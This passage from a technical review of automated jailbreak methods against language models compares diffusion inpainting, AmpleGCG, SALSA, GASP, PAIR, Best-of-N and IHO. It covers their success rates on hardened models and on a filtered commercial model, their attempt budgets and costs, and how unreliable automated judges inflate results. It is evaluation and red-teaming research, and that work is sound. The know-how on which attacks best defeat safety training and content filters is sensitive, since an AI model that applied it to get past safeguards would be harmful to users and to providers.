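Lüdke and colleagues checked whether these results depend on the judge or the benchmark. With HarmBench's judge in place of StrongREJECT, inpainting scored 82% on LAT, 91% on Circuit Breakers and 45% on MixAT. With HarmBench's behaviours and the original judge, it scored 89.5%, 87% and 68.5% respectively. It beat Best-of-N every time, though by only six points on Circuit Breakers with HarmBench's judge. The MixAT result is the least certain, since changing the judge roughly halved it.

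ASR at 2,000 attempts can be high even when almost every prompt fails. If α were 0.002 for every behaviour, the expected ASR would be 98%, although 499 prompts in 500 would fail. *All you need to break LLMs*, which starts from a diffusion model of the same kind, found that the untrained model's unsuccessful prompts were often empty or gibberish, so some of the failures are not really attempts.

### Unequal budgets

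Best-of-N and the paraphrases had the same number of attempts as inpainting, but several other baselines had far fewer. Lüdke and colleagues generally kept each attack's default settings. For PAIR, this meant 20 prompts in a single conversation, a hundredth of inpainting's budget, with Vicuna as the generator. Chao, Robey and colleagues had allowed PAIR 90 prompts, divided among 30 short conversations, and used a different generator.

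In the first version of the diffusion paper, PAIR set up in this way reached 28% on Llama 3 8B, 15% on LAT and 7% on Circuit Breakers. AutoDAN, which evolves hand-written jailbreaks by mutation and selection, reached 60%, 2% and 2% on the same models in 100 rounds. The shortfall is hard to divide between the methods and their budgets. With an α of 0.002, a generator would have an ASR of 4% after 20 independent draws and 98% after 2,000, so the budget alone could explain a large gap. PAIR's prompts are not independent draws, but the same caution applies. When *All you need to break LLMs* gave PAIR and inpainting 512 attempts each under a stricter threshold, PAIR did better than inpainting on Qwen 2.5 7B and worse on LAT and Circuit Breakers.

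GCG produces few finished prompts, but each one takes a great deal of computation, so matching the number of prompts wouldn't make the comparison fair. The first version of the paper therefore also compared attacks by estimated computation, and inpainting had the highest ASR for a given amount of computation on most targets. The estimate leaves out the computation the target uses to answer the finished prompts, which favours a method that sends 2,000 of them.

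### Is it more than paraphrasing?

Lüdke and colleagues used the paraphrases in the table above to test whether any language model would do about as well if it reworded each request 2,000 times. They asked two versions of Llama 3 8B to rephrase each request without changing what it asked for. The ordinary version often refused to rewrite a harmful request, which partly explains its low scores. The uncensored version refused much less often, so it is the better control.

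Even plain paraphrasing was a strong attack on two of the three hardened models. On LAT, the uncensored model's paraphrases succeeded on 59% of behaviours, compared with 20% for GCG and 6% for Best-of-N. On MixAT, they succeeded on 20%, compared with 1% for GCG and 2% for Best-of-N. So on these two models, a good part of inpainting's lead over the older attacks doesn't depend on working back from an answer. On the third model, Circuit Breakers, Best-of-N's typing errors succeeded much more often than the paraphrases did.

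Inpainting still outperformed paraphrasing by 39 points on LAT, 59 on Circuit Breakers and 68 on MixAT. Extra information can't explain much of this gap, because the fixed opening does little more than restate the request, which the paraphraser also received. Since both methods also used the same number of prompts, the control is good evidence that the diffusion model's prompts differ from ordinary rewordings in some way that makes them more effective.

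The comparison doesn't show that the difference comes from modelling prompts and responses jointly. The paraphraser was instructed to keep the underlying request the same, a constraint the diffusion model didn't have. Some example prompts that Lüdke and colleagues publish ask for something related to the behaviour instead of restating it, and a target model may be more likely to answer a related question. Also, 2,000 paraphrases of one sentence probably include many near-repeats, so the paraphraser may have made fewer distinct attempts.

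A closer control would give an uncensored left-to-right model the same opening and ask it for any text that might have come before it. If the resulting prompts worked as well as the diffusion model's, the freedom to depart from the request would be the more likely explanation. If they worked much worse, the case for the joint model would be considerably stronger.

### Do better models of text make better attackers?

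To test the fidelity argument's prediction that generators trained on more text do better, Lüdke and colleagues repeated the attack with three diffusion models:

| Diffusion model | Training tokens | Phi 4 Mini | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | LAT | Circuit Breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 0.58 trillion | 76% | 100% | 70% | 3% | 39% | 5% |
| LLaDA | 2.3 trillion | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% | 98% | 80% |
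| LLaDA-MoE | 20 trillion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 88% |

On every target, the models trained on more text did at least as well as those trained on less. This supports the prediction, but nearly all of the improvement is between Dream and LLaDA. LLaDA-MoE was trained on almost nine times as much text as LLaDA, and its ASR is two points higher on LAT and Circuit Breakers and eight points higher on MixAT. LLaDA's ASR was already close to 100% on most targets, so it had little room to rise, and a difference of eight behaviours in a hundred could be partly chance. The number of prompts needed for the first success would distinguish the two LLaDA models better.

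The models also differ in more than the amount of training text. Only Dream began as a left-to-right model, so its 0.58 trillion tokens exclude the text it learned from before switching to diffusion training, and that earlier training may have left it less able to work backwards. LLaDA-MoE, unlike LLaDA, has a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. With three models and at least three differences between them, the experiment can't isolate the effect of data. Comparing saved copies of a single model from different stages of its training would be a much cleaner test, because the architecture and training method would stay the same.

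Lüdke and colleagues present another result as evidence of fidelity. They stopped the diffusion model at successive stages of filling in a prompt and sent the partial prompts to Llama 3 8B. Among attacks that eventually succeeded, the judged harm of the answers rose steadily. The theory predicts this pattern, but almost any method that builds a prompt gradually would produce it, since an unfinished prompt usually contains less of the request than a finished one.

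They also tried steering the diffusion model towards a particular target. At each stage, the model generated several options for the next step, and they kept the one that made the harmful opening most probable under the target. This raised the success rate per prompt, including on LAT and Circuit Breakers, which is consistent with the idea that what the diffusion model tends to generate only partly matches what works on a given target. The method leaves the generator's weights unchanged, but it loses much of the original attack's convenience because it needs the target's token probabilities and much more computation.

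Lüdke and colleagues report that instruction tuning made LLaDA worse at generating attacks, and that the tuned version performed poorly, though they give no figures. They suggest that this tuning teaches the model to predict responses from prompts, and that the model appears to lose the ability to predict prompts from responses. That would fit the theory well, because the tuned model's distribution of prompts given a response would have moved away from that of ordinary text. An evaluator should therefore use the base model, the version that developers release before any tuning for conversation.

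### A bug in the code, and two versions of the results

In an appendix footnote, *All you need to break LLMs* reports a bug in the code that generated prompts for the original diffusion study, but doesn't describe it. The researchers who found the bug told Lüdke and colleagues, who have since fixed it, and the experiments in *All you need to break LLMs* use the corrected code. The current version of the diffusion paper doesn't mention the bug, so it is unclear whether its results come from the corrected code.

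The main ASR results rose between versions, from 91% to 98% on LAT and from 93% to 100% on Circuit Breakers, while most figures on ordinary models stayed at 100%. Part of the increase comes from changing the generator used for the main results from LLaDA to LLaDA-MoE. With LLaDA in both versions, the ASR rose from 91% to 96% on LAT and from 93% to 98% on Circuit Breakers, and fell from 100% to 99% on the ordinary Llama 3 8B. The first version also tested Gemma 3 1B, a small ordinary model on which inpainting scored 99%. It had no results for MixAT, the target most resistant to inpainting.

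The baselines changed less. GCG went from 71% to 70% on Llama 3 8B and from 7% to 8% on Circuit Breakers, and stayed at 20% on LAT. Best-of-N went from 3% to 6% on LAT and from 78% to 77% on Circuit Breakers. LLaDA's five-point rise is only slightly larger than these shifts, so it could be partly due to the fix, random variation or other changes between the versions. The first version's results were not much higher than the current ones, which is some reassurance that the bug had not inflated them.

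Other groups have had little chance to check the work by Lüdke and colleagues. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found only four published papers that use diffusion models to attack language models or other text systems. They noted that the code for the Lüdke paper was not yet available, which limited replication. The researchers who found the bug ran the attack, but they work in the same university department as Lüdke and colleagues.

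## Experiments with trained generators, and what they cost

Most prompts from an untrained generator fail. Training should shift its probability towards prompts that work, which raises the coverage α and reduces the number of attempts each behaviour needs. But training usually takes attempts on a target too, sometimes tens of thousands, so a trained generator can have a higher attack success rate (ASR) at a fixed budget and still need more attempts in total. The methods differ mainly in whether the generator imitates stored attacks or learns from a search or a judge's scores.

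### Imitating the suffixes that GCG finds

Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found that GCG discards most of the working suffixes it generates. It keeps only the suffix with the lowest loss on the affirmative opening. That loss can be low even when the loss on the first token is high, and a target model that begins with a word of refusal usually goes on to refuse. In a sample of 30 requests to Llama 2 7B, GCG's final suffix worked on 20%. When Liao and Sun tried every candidate from the search, at least one worked on 77% of the requests, and those requests had an average of over 12,000 working suffixes each.

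AmpleGCG is a language model fine-tuned on about 58,000 pairs of a request and a working suffix, taken from 318 AdvBench requests. Training only makes each of these suffixes more probable given its request, so the model learns nothing from suffixes that failed. On 100 other AdvBench requests, the ASR on Llama 2 7B was 83% with 50 suffixes per request and 99% with 200. GCG had searched for a suffix for each request separately and found none that worked for 56 of them. AmpleGCG succeeded on 96% of those 56 with 100 suffixes per request, so it had evidently learned patterns that work across requests. The target and the judges (a list of refusal phrases and a classifier) are now old, so the 99% is mainly of historical interest.

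AmpleGCG writes 200 suffixes in about four seconds, but its training data came from running GCG on 445 requests. GCG took 122 hours for the 100 test requests on one processor, so at the same rate the training data would take roughly 540 hours. Liao and Sun also tested an alternative that needs much less computing time. They ran GCG for six hours to find a suffix that works on many requests at once, and kept the best suffix from each step. The resulting 257 suffixes had an ASR of 94%, against 99% for the same number from AmpleGCG.

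*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) trains a generator that doesn't take the request as input. The generator is a variational autoencoder trained on 1,686 GCG suffixes from a public collection. One small network compresses each suffix into a vector and a second reconstructs the suffix from it, while a penalty keeps the vectors close to a standard normal distribution. The second network then produces new suffixes by decoding random vectors. With 100 suffixes per request on 100 AdvBench requests, the ASR was 96% on Llama 2 13B and 100% on both Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. None of the training suffixes came from these models.

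On Llama 2 13B, a single suffix succeeded 5% of the time. If α were 0.05 for every request, the coverage formula would predict an ASR of 54% after 15 attempts, 72% after 25 and 92% after 50. The measured rates were 48%, 73% and 84%. The requests therefore seem to differ in difficulty much less than the behaviours in most of the experiments above, which is what one would expect from suffixes that work regardless of the request. (The 5% itself rests on only five successes.)

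A generator that perfectly imitated the stored suffixes would succeed no more often than suffixes drawn from them at random. Rajput and Subramanyam made this comparison on GPT-4o, where random draws succeeded on 32% of requests and generated suffixes on 45%. The generator may have improved on its examples, but with 100 requests per condition, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time. Most of the generator's success on GPT-4o could come from the stored suffixes.

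### Alternating search with fine-tuning

AdvPrompter, a 2024 method by Paulus and colleagues, alternates between searching for suffixes that work on a target model and fine-tuning the generator to write them. Each search starts from the improved generator, so the training examples improve as the generator does, unlike a fixed collection of suffixes. The search builds suffixes token by token and needs more than black-box access to the target.

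*GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) searches for adversarial suffixes using only the target model's replies. Its generator first learns to imitate readable suffixes written by an uncensored model, which may or may not work as attacks. For each request, the generator then writes a set of candidates, and its internal activations give each one a position in a vector space. *GASP* searches this space by latent Bayesian optimisation. It tests a few candidates and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an untested candidate's score from the scores of its neighbours and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. It then tests a candidate with a high predicted score or high uncertainty, updates the model and repeats. Finally, it fine-tunes the generator to prefer the suffixes that did best.

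Basani and Zhang's search moves through a continuous space and converts each point back into text by taking the nearest existing candidate. It therefore chooses among suffixes the generator has already written rather than inventing new ones. The search reduces the number of queries to the target on unpromising candidates.

GASP was tested on 100 new requests, with ten attempts at each. StrongREJECT and GASPEval judged the results. GASPEval, a list of 21 questions for a language model, had also guided GASP's training.

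| Target | AdvPrompter, StrongREJECT | AdvPrompter, GASPEval | GASP, StrongREJECT | GASP, GASPEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 77% | 84% | 82% |
| Falcon 7B | 92% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 17% | 31% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8% | 5% | 34% | 71% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 7% | 31% | 64% |

GASP did better than AdvPrompter on every target under both judges, but on the three Llama models its ASR was about twice as high under GASPEval as under StrongREJECT. Basani and Zhang argue that StrongREJECT is stricter and often misses subtle jailbreaks. But if GASPEval were just more lenient, it should also have raised AdvPrompter's scores on these models, and it barely changed them. GASP seems more likely to have learned partly to elicit answers that GASPEval overrates. An ASR of about a third is therefore the safer estimate for the Llama models.

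The choice of test requests also affected the results. On Llama 2 7B, AdvPrompter's ASR under GASPEval fell from 51% on AdvBench to 7% on the new requests, while GASP's went from 63% to 64%.

### Learning from the judge's scores

The remaining methods learn directly from how a judge scores the target's answers. VERA also rewards plausible and varied prompts. It restarts training for each behaviour and stops at the first success, so the training is the search, and the compute it uses isn't spread over other behaviours. The 94% ASR in the earlier comparison therefore isn't comparable with a rate on behaviours the generator wasn't trained on.

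Jailbreak-R1, by Guo and colleagues (2025), uses reinforcement learning to train one generator for many behaviours. Each update changes the generator, so the next update needs new prompts and new answers from the target. According to *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, the method also needs seed data, auxiliary models and several stages of training. Reinforcement learning can also narrow a generator to a few kinds of attack, as happened in work by Perez and colleagues.

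*All you need to break LLMs* introduces Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), which gets more training out of each answer. The generator is LLaDA, one of the diffusion models that Lüdke and colleagues used without training. In each cycle it writes prompts for a set of behaviours, the target answers them and StrongREJECT scores the answers. For each behaviour, the researchers pair a few of the highest-scoring prompts with the same number of the lowest-scoring ones. They then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises, averaged over the pairs,

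−log σ( β × [ log( g(x⁺) / g₀(x⁺) ) − log( g(x⁻) / g₀(x⁻) ) ] ).

Here x⁺ is the better prompt in the pair and x⁻ is the worse one, g is the probability under the generator in training, and g₀ is the probability under the original model. σ(t) is 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). A larger β keeps the generator closer to the original. Before training, g equals g₀ and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the better prompt gains probability relative to the worse one. Training reuses the same pairs for many rounds of updates, so the target has to answer new prompts only for occasional checks and at the start of the next cycle.

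The loss depends on which prompt in a pair scored higher, but not on how much higher. The researchers therefore treat a prompt as the better one only if it scores at least 0.35, and a behaviour with no such prompt contributes no pairs. They later count an answer as a success only if it scores above 0.8, so the generator can learn from partly harmful answers before it has had any success.

Training can also lower a generator's success rate. The researchers applied the same training to PAIR, with Llama 3 8B as the generator. The attack success rate (ASR) rose on every target they tested except Circuit Breakers, where it fell even though the average score on the training behaviours had risen from 0.07 to 0.31. They suspect that the generator learned to ask milder questions, which more often drew a somewhat harmful answer but rarely one that scored above 0.8.

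The diffusion model also learns more basic things during training, such as not to write the empty prompts mentioned earlier. Part of IHO's advantage over the untrained model therefore comes from simply writing complete prompts, and a simple filter might achieve some of the same improvement.

### Trained and untrained generators at 512 attempts

The IHO researchers trained a separate generator for each target on 60 of the 100 JailbreakBench behaviours and tested it on the other 40. Each attack below had 512 attempts per behaviour, and success required a StrongREJECT score above 0.8. Two of the targets had a detector that replaces harmful answers with a refusal. In this experiment, CAT is a hardened version of Llama 2 7B, not of Llama 3 8B.

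| Target | PAIR | Best-of-N | Jailbreak-R1 | Untrained diffusion | IHO | Untrained diffusion, held-out | IHO, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68% | 45% | 85% | 57% | 88% | 53% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 50% | 92% | 68% | 87% | 68% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with detector | 22% | 10% | 38% | 33% | 55% | 30% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33% | 73% | 72% | 58% | 73% | 50% | 80% |
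| Circuit Breakers | 5% | 5% | 13% | 32% | 62% | 25% | 72% |
| Circuit Breakers with detector | 7% | 3% | 7% | 13% | 35% | 20% | 57% |
| LAT | 5% | 0% | 22% | 17% | 55% | 23% | 45% |
| CAT | 15% | 0% | 42% | 12% | 57% | 23% | 53% |

(The columns without a label are for the 60 training behaviours.)

IHO had or tied for the highest ASR on every target except Qwen 2.5 7B. Its lead was largest on the hardened models. On Circuit Breakers, it succeeded on 62% of the training behaviours, compared with 32% for the untrained diffusion model. It did about as well on the held-out behaviours, so it had learned more than prompts for particular requests. The held-out set was probably a little easier, since most of the other attacks also scored higher on it.

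At equal budgets, untrained diffusion loses most of the lead it had in the experiments of Lüdke and colleagues. It reached 58% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 73% for Best-of-N, and 12% on CAT, compared with 42% for Jailbreak-R1. PAIR also beat it on both Qwen models without a detector. Leaving IHO aside, untrained diffusion came first only on the two Circuit Breakers targets. With 60 behaviours, a difference of about ten points could be chance, but the gaps on Llama 3 8B and the Qwen models are all in the same direction.

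The researchers used the published Jailbreak-R1 model without further training, so neither it nor the untrained diffusion model had adapted to these targets. Jailbreak-R1 beat the diffusion model on six of the eight targets. This is reasonable evidence that training a generator elsewhere can help on a new target, though the two generators also differ in other ways, including their underlying language models. IHO's lead over Jailbreak-R1 is harder to interpret, because only IHO had trained on the target.

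The threshold of 0.8 explains some of the difference from earlier results. At a threshold of 0.5, Best-of-N, which relies on random typing errors, succeeded on 55% of the training behaviours on Circuit Breakers, close to the high figure that Lüdke and colleagues found. At 0.8 it succeeded on only 5%, so most of its successes at the lower threshold were answers that scored below 0.8. Raising the threshold also reduced the success rate of untrained diffusion on Circuit Breakers from 83% to 32%, and that of IHO from 100% to 62%.

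IHO's training optimised the score from StrongREJECT, the same judge that measured its success. As a check, the researchers scored the held-out results again with HarmBench's judge. Under this judge, training raised the ASR on LAT from 33% to 53%, about the same gain as under StrongREJECT. On CAT, the ASR rose from 28% to 53%. On Circuit Breakers, it rose only from 50% to 60%, compared with 25% to 72% under StrongREJECT. The improvement on LAT and CAT therefore appears reliable, but its size on Circuit Breakers depends heavily on the judge. A human audit also lowered the estimates, most of all on Circuit Breakers.

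The researchers also attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model that its provider protects with a content filter. With 128 attempts per behaviour, the attack success rate was 85% for IHO trained on this target, 27.5% for untrained diffusion and 22.5% for Jailbreak-R1. The gap suggests that IHO's training works without knowledge of the target's defences.

### What the published costs leave out

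A full account of the cost has four entries: training the generator, writing the prompts, getting answers from the target and judging them. For B behaviours with N attempts each, the total is

training + B × N × (writing + answering + judging).

Most published efficiency figures cover only one of these entries:

| Work | Published figure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and Sun | 4 seconds for 200 suffixes | Writing | GCG runs for the training data, fine-tuning, answering, judging |
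| Rajput and Subramanyam | 0.041 seconds for 100 suffixes | Writing | GCG runs for the training data, training, answering, judging |
| Basani and Zhang | Training 1.75 times faster than AdvPrompter's | Training | All costs of later attempts |
| Lüdke and colleagues | ASR for a given amount of computation | Writing | The target's answers to the finished prompts |
| *All you need to break LLMs* | Computation needed for an ASR of 30% | Writing | Training, answering, judging |

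The IHO researchers' timings show how much these omissions matter. They measured the untrained diffusion model on six targets and chose a prompt length of 32 tokens for IHO. At that length, one attempt took 1.1 to 1.3 seconds on average, including about 0.28 seconds to write the prompt. The target's answer and the judging took most of the rest. Even if writing the prompt took no time, the attack would run only about 1.3 times as fast.

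SALSA's main efficiency claim is that it writes 100 suffixes about 85 times as fast as AmpleGCG-Plus, a successor to AmpleGCG, taking 0.041 seconds instead of 3.46. But if answering and judging take about 0.9 seconds per attempt, as in the IHO timings, 100 attempts need another 90 seconds with either generator, and the whole attack would be only about 4% faster. This is a rough estimate because the two studies used different models and hardware, but no plausible adjustment would make the whole attack 85 times as fast.

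The diffusion study leaves out the time taken by the target and the judge, and the size of this omission depends on how many targets share the prompts. With 64-token prompts, the length used in that study, the IHO researchers measured about 1.7 seconds per attempt, including about 0.8 for writing the prompt, so the omission would be roughly half the total. Sharing the prompts among six targets divides the writing time per target by six, but each target still has to produce its own answer. At these speeds, answering and judging 2,000 attempts on one behaviour would take about half an hour per target.

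The computation figures in *All you need to break LLMs* need more correction. IHO needed 11 attempts per behaviour to reach an ASR of 30%, and untrained diffusion needed 252. The researchers multiply each number by the computation needed to write one prompt, which makes IHO about 95 times as efficient. Fewer attempts account for a factor of about 23. The remaining factor of four comes from writing shorter prompts in fewer steps. An untrained generator could do that too, with little loss of success in the researchers' own tests.

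Their estimates for PAIR and Jailbreak-R1 also appear to contain an error. They multiply the computation for each prompt by 75, the number of steps in the original diffusion attack. Models that write from left to right don't repeat the whole prompt in this way, and PAIR made only one pass with no revisions in this comparison. Without the factor of 75, Jailbreak-R1's total for its 71 attempts falls from 68 times IHO's to slightly below it. IHO still needs far fewer attempts, which matters more once the computation needed for the target's answers is included.

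With a commercial target, each attempt also costs money and may attract attention. The IHO researchers had research access for this kind of testing and planned to test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments. A method that needs many thousands of training queries runs a greater risk of suspension than one that needs a few hundred.

### When does training pay for itself?

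Calculating a break-even point requires the number of attempts that IHO's training takes. The researchers list 15,360 training samples and six cycles, but don't specify whether the samples are per cycle or in total. Their pseudocode draws a fresh set of the stated size in every cycle, and for their experiments on single behaviours they list 512 samples for both the one-cycle tests and the six-cycle version. Both details suggest 15,360 samples per cycle, which would make 92,160 attempts in total, or 1,536 for each of the 60 training behaviours.

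Suppose that an untrained generator needs n₀ attempts per behaviour to reach some ASR, and a trained one needs n₁. If all attempts cost the same, training pays for itself once the number of behaviours exceeds

training attempts / (n₀ − n₁).

For an ASR of 30%, n₀ is 252 and n₁ is 11, so training saves 241 attempts per behaviour. The break-even point is 92,160 / 241, or 383 behaviours. Different assumptions change it considerably:

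| Assumption | Training attempts | Attempts saved per behaviour | Behaviours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,360 samples per cycle | 92,160 | 241 | 383 |
| The same, with all possible progress checks | 113,664 | 241 | 472 |
| 15,360 samples in total, without checks | 15,360 | 241 | 64 |
| Per cycle, compared with published Jailbreak-R1 | 92,160 | 60 | 1,536 |

The researchers check progress with batches of 512 attempts to decide when to end a cycle. They may need fewer than the second row assumes, because they stop early when the score no longer improves. The last row uses Jailbreak-R1's 71 attempts as n₀ and applies to an evaluator who can use the trained model as it is.

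JailbreakBench has only 100 behaviours, so an evaluator with a single target would not reach 383. Four targets would be enough if one trained generator worked equally well on all of them. If each target needed its own generator, adding targets wouldn't help, because the amount of training would rise in proportion.

Adjusting for the time each attempt takes changes the result only moderately. At the measured times of about 1.7 seconds per attempt for the original untrained attack and 1.2 for IHO, the break-even point falls to roughly 270 behaviours, not counting the computation for updating the generator. Training might also need fewer attempts than the researchers used. In their tests on single behaviours with one cycle, results stopped improving beyond 128 samples, half the number per behaviour in the joint training. If 128 were enough there too, the break-even point would be 192 behaviours,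 counting attempts rather than time.

The required attack success rate probably matters more than any of these factors. A target of 30% favours the untrained generator, because it can reach that rate by succeeding on the easier behaviours. But if it needed 5,000 attempts per behaviour to match what a trained generator achieves in 500, training would save 4,500 attempts per behaviour, and after 21 behaviours the savings would make up for the attempts used in training. These numbers are hypothetical, since nobody has yet run the untrained generator for long enough at the threshold of 0.8 to measure how many attempts it needs.

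IHO and the untrained LLaDA can be roughly compared at the threshold of 0.5. For each training behaviour, IHO used 1,536 attempts in training and 512 in testing, or 2,048 in total. With 2,000 attempts in the diffusion study, the untrained LLaDA reached at least 96% on Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers and LAT, while IHO reached 100% on all three. The two studies used different numbers of behaviours, and the bug in the original diffusion code adds some doubt. Still, the two methods show almost no difference at this threshold once the training attempts are included. An evaluator testing one model on a fixed list of behaviours, and accepting a score of 0.5 as success, may do just as well by using the training queries for more attempts with an untrained generator.

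## Human labels against automated judges

More attempts with an untrained generator help only if the judge correctly identifies which ones worked. Each extra attempt is another chance for the judge to mislabel a harmless answer as harmful, and one such error is enough for the behaviour to count as broken.

### How false positives add up

Suppose that a generator never elicits anything harmful, and that the judge wrongly flags a share ε of the harmless answers. If its mistakes are independent, the coverage formula applies with ε in place of α. The measured ASR after N attempts is then

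1 − (1 − ε)^N.

If the judge mislabels 0.5% of harmless answers (ε = 0.5%), this harmless generator has a measured ASR of about 10% after 20 attempts and 92% after 500. Keeping the measured ASR below 5% at 500 attempts requires a judge that mislabels no more than about one in 10,000 harmless answers.

Researchers who check judges against human labels usually find far more mistakes than that. *ATTCK-R* (2026) estimates a false-positive rate of about 12% from 279 conversations that two doctoral students labelled. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 answers from HarmBench's validation set. HarmBench's own classifier had a precision of 0.835, meaning that 16.5% of the answers it flagged as harmful were false positives.

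These rates would be disastrous over 500 attempts, but they come from sets with many harmful and borderline answers. Most answers in a long attack on a robust model are plain refusals, which are much easier to judge. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Best-of-N made 512 attempts on each of 60 behaviours against both LAT and CAT, and StrongREJECT scored none of the 61,440 answers above 0.5. The value of ε therefore depends on what the target writes as well as on the judge. Circuit Breakers is harder to judge because it often produces gibberish, and two versions of Llama Guard gave that gibberish high harm scores in the IHO researchers' tests.

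False positives also make up a larger share of the flagged answers when real successes are rare. If α is 0.05% and ε is 0.5%, only about one flagged answer in eleven is harmful, even if the judge catches every harmful one. Hardened targets have the lowest α, so their results need the most checking.

Judges also miss harmful answers. *ATTCK-R* estimates the miss rate at 15%, and the three general-purpose chat models that Gao prompted to act as judges missed between 35% and 94%. Random misses matter less as the budget grows, because an attack needs only one success. If five answers are harmful and the judge misses each independently with 15% probability, it will miss all five less than once in 10,000 cases. False positives, however, accumulate as the budget grows.

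### The Coin Flip audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges on answers from actual attacks. Two of its authors, Leo Schwinn and Stephan Günnemann, also worked on the diffusion attack and IHO. The researchers took 100 HarmBench behaviours and attacked four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen 3 32B. They used five attacks:

- direct prompting, which sends the plain request and samples repeated answers
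- GCG
- GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's score to guide its search
- PAIR
- Best-of-N, with up to 10,000 attempts per request

People then rated answers from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. A 3 meant partial compliance, with caveats or incomplete instructions. The labellers assessed whether the model complied, not whether its instructions would work, so a willing but useless answer could count as harmful. This standard is fairly lenient, which makes the number of false positives more striking.

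The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size and make-up of the data. It mostly gives the total as 6,642 labels but once as 6,442. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired labellers for 4,272, which adds up to 6,642, so 6,442 is probably a typing error. The paper also gives the share of harmful answers as 78%, but their number as 1,437, which is 22% of the total. The percentages appear to be swapped. The 78% also conflicts with the paper's statement that the number of answers falls with each step from 1 to 5, because the top three levels then can't contain more than 60% of them. If 22% is right, more than three quarters of the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged were harmless.

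The researchers used these labels to test four other judges: HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge, Aegis-Guard and Llama Guard 3. For the main comparison, they balanced the data so that each combination of attack and model had equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, which meant guessing would be right half the time. On direct prompting, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on those from the large Gemma. Overall, smaller models' answers were slightly harder to judge.

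A different threshold would not have helped much. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, the probability that a random harmful answer scores higher than a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG. Guessing would give 0.5.

However, the "coin flip" in the title describes a selected group of answers. StrongREJECT scored all the answers first, and people labelled only those it scored above 0.5. This saved a great deal of labelling but removed nearly all the easy refusals. Suppose a judge is right about 950 plain refusals and about half of 50 difficult answers. It is about 97.5% accurate overall, but it would appear no better than chance in an audit of the difficult answers alone. Gao found that HarmBench's classifier agreed with people 90% of the time on a broader set, though HarmBench's developers had made that set to validate the classifier.

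The audit also provides very little evidence about harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the answers it scored at 0.5 or below. Correcting an ASR with these labels can therefore only lower it.

Best-of-N gained the most from false positives. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR before the researchers corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. It makes many attempts without learning which ones work, so the judge's chances to mistake a failure for a success grow much faster than its real successes. This fits the sharp fall in its ASR on Circuit Breakers when the IHO researchers raised the threshold.

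A diffusion model that sends 2,000 prompts per behaviour has the same weakness in principle. The audit didn't cover that attack, and *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* reports no human labels, so its high attack success rates on hardened models come only from automated judges.

### What a stricter threshold changes

The IHO researchers' results show how much depends on the threshold. Each attack below had 512 attempts on each of the 60 training behaviours, with StrongREJECT as the judge:

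| Attack and target | ASR at 0.5 | ASR at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained diffusion on Circuit Breakers | 83% | 32% |
| Best-of-N on Qwen 2.5 32B | 100% | 45% |
| GCG on Qwen 2.5 32B | 95% | 68% |
| PAIR on LAT | 68% | 5% |
| GCG on LAT | 48% | 10% |

For untrained diffusion on Circuit Breakers, 31 of the 60 behaviours had a best score between 0.5 and 0.8, so whether they count as successes depends on the threshold. The threshold can also change which attack looks better. On Qwen 2.5 32B, Best-of-N was slightly ahead of GCG at a threshold of 0.5 but 23 points behind at 0.8.

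An answer that scores 0.6 may be harmful rather than a false positive, but short on detail, which lowers a StrongREJECT score by design. Raising the threshold removes some false positives but also makes the definition of success stricter, and only human labels can separate the two effects.

### IHO's human audit

One of the IHO researchers labelled some of the answers that scored above 0.8, from attacks on a Qwen model, Circuit Breakers and GLM-5.3-Flash with 128 attempts per behaviour. The researcher saw only the original behaviour and the target's answer, and did not know which attack or defence had produced the answer. For each combination of attack and target, the researcher labelled 100 of these answers, or all of them if there were fewer.

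For untrained diffusion on Circuit Breakers, the judge had flagged only 65 answers, so the human labels covered all of them. The ASR was 36.7% (22 of 60 behaviours) according to the judge and 11.7% (7 of 60) according to the human labels, so about two thirds of the apparent successes disappeared even at the stricter threshold.

The judge's figure of 36.7% is higher than the 32% in the table above, although the audit used a quarter as many attempts. More attempts can't lower the ASR within a single run, so the two figures probably come from different runs.

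The audit also gives a rough value for ε. The 60 behaviours received 7,680 attempts in total. At least 15 flagged answers were harmless, one for each behaviour that the labels ruled out. At most 58 were harmless, since at least 7 were harmful. The false-positive rate was therefore between about 0.2% and 0.8% of attempts, so the 0.5% in the earlier calculation is realistic for this judge and target.

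After correction, IHO still did clearly better than untrained diffusion, including on Circuit Breakers, so its training did more than teach it to exploit the judge. The size of its lead is less certain. With only one annotator, there is no way to tell how often two people would disagree, and with 7 successes in 60, the true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 6% to 22% because of chance alone.

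High precision is possible in other settings. In *Break Me If You Can* (2026), three models voted on each answer, and people confirmed 94.2% of the answers that the majority had flagged. The attack and the targets were different, so evaluators can't assume that judges in other studies are equally precise.

### Prompts that ask for something milder

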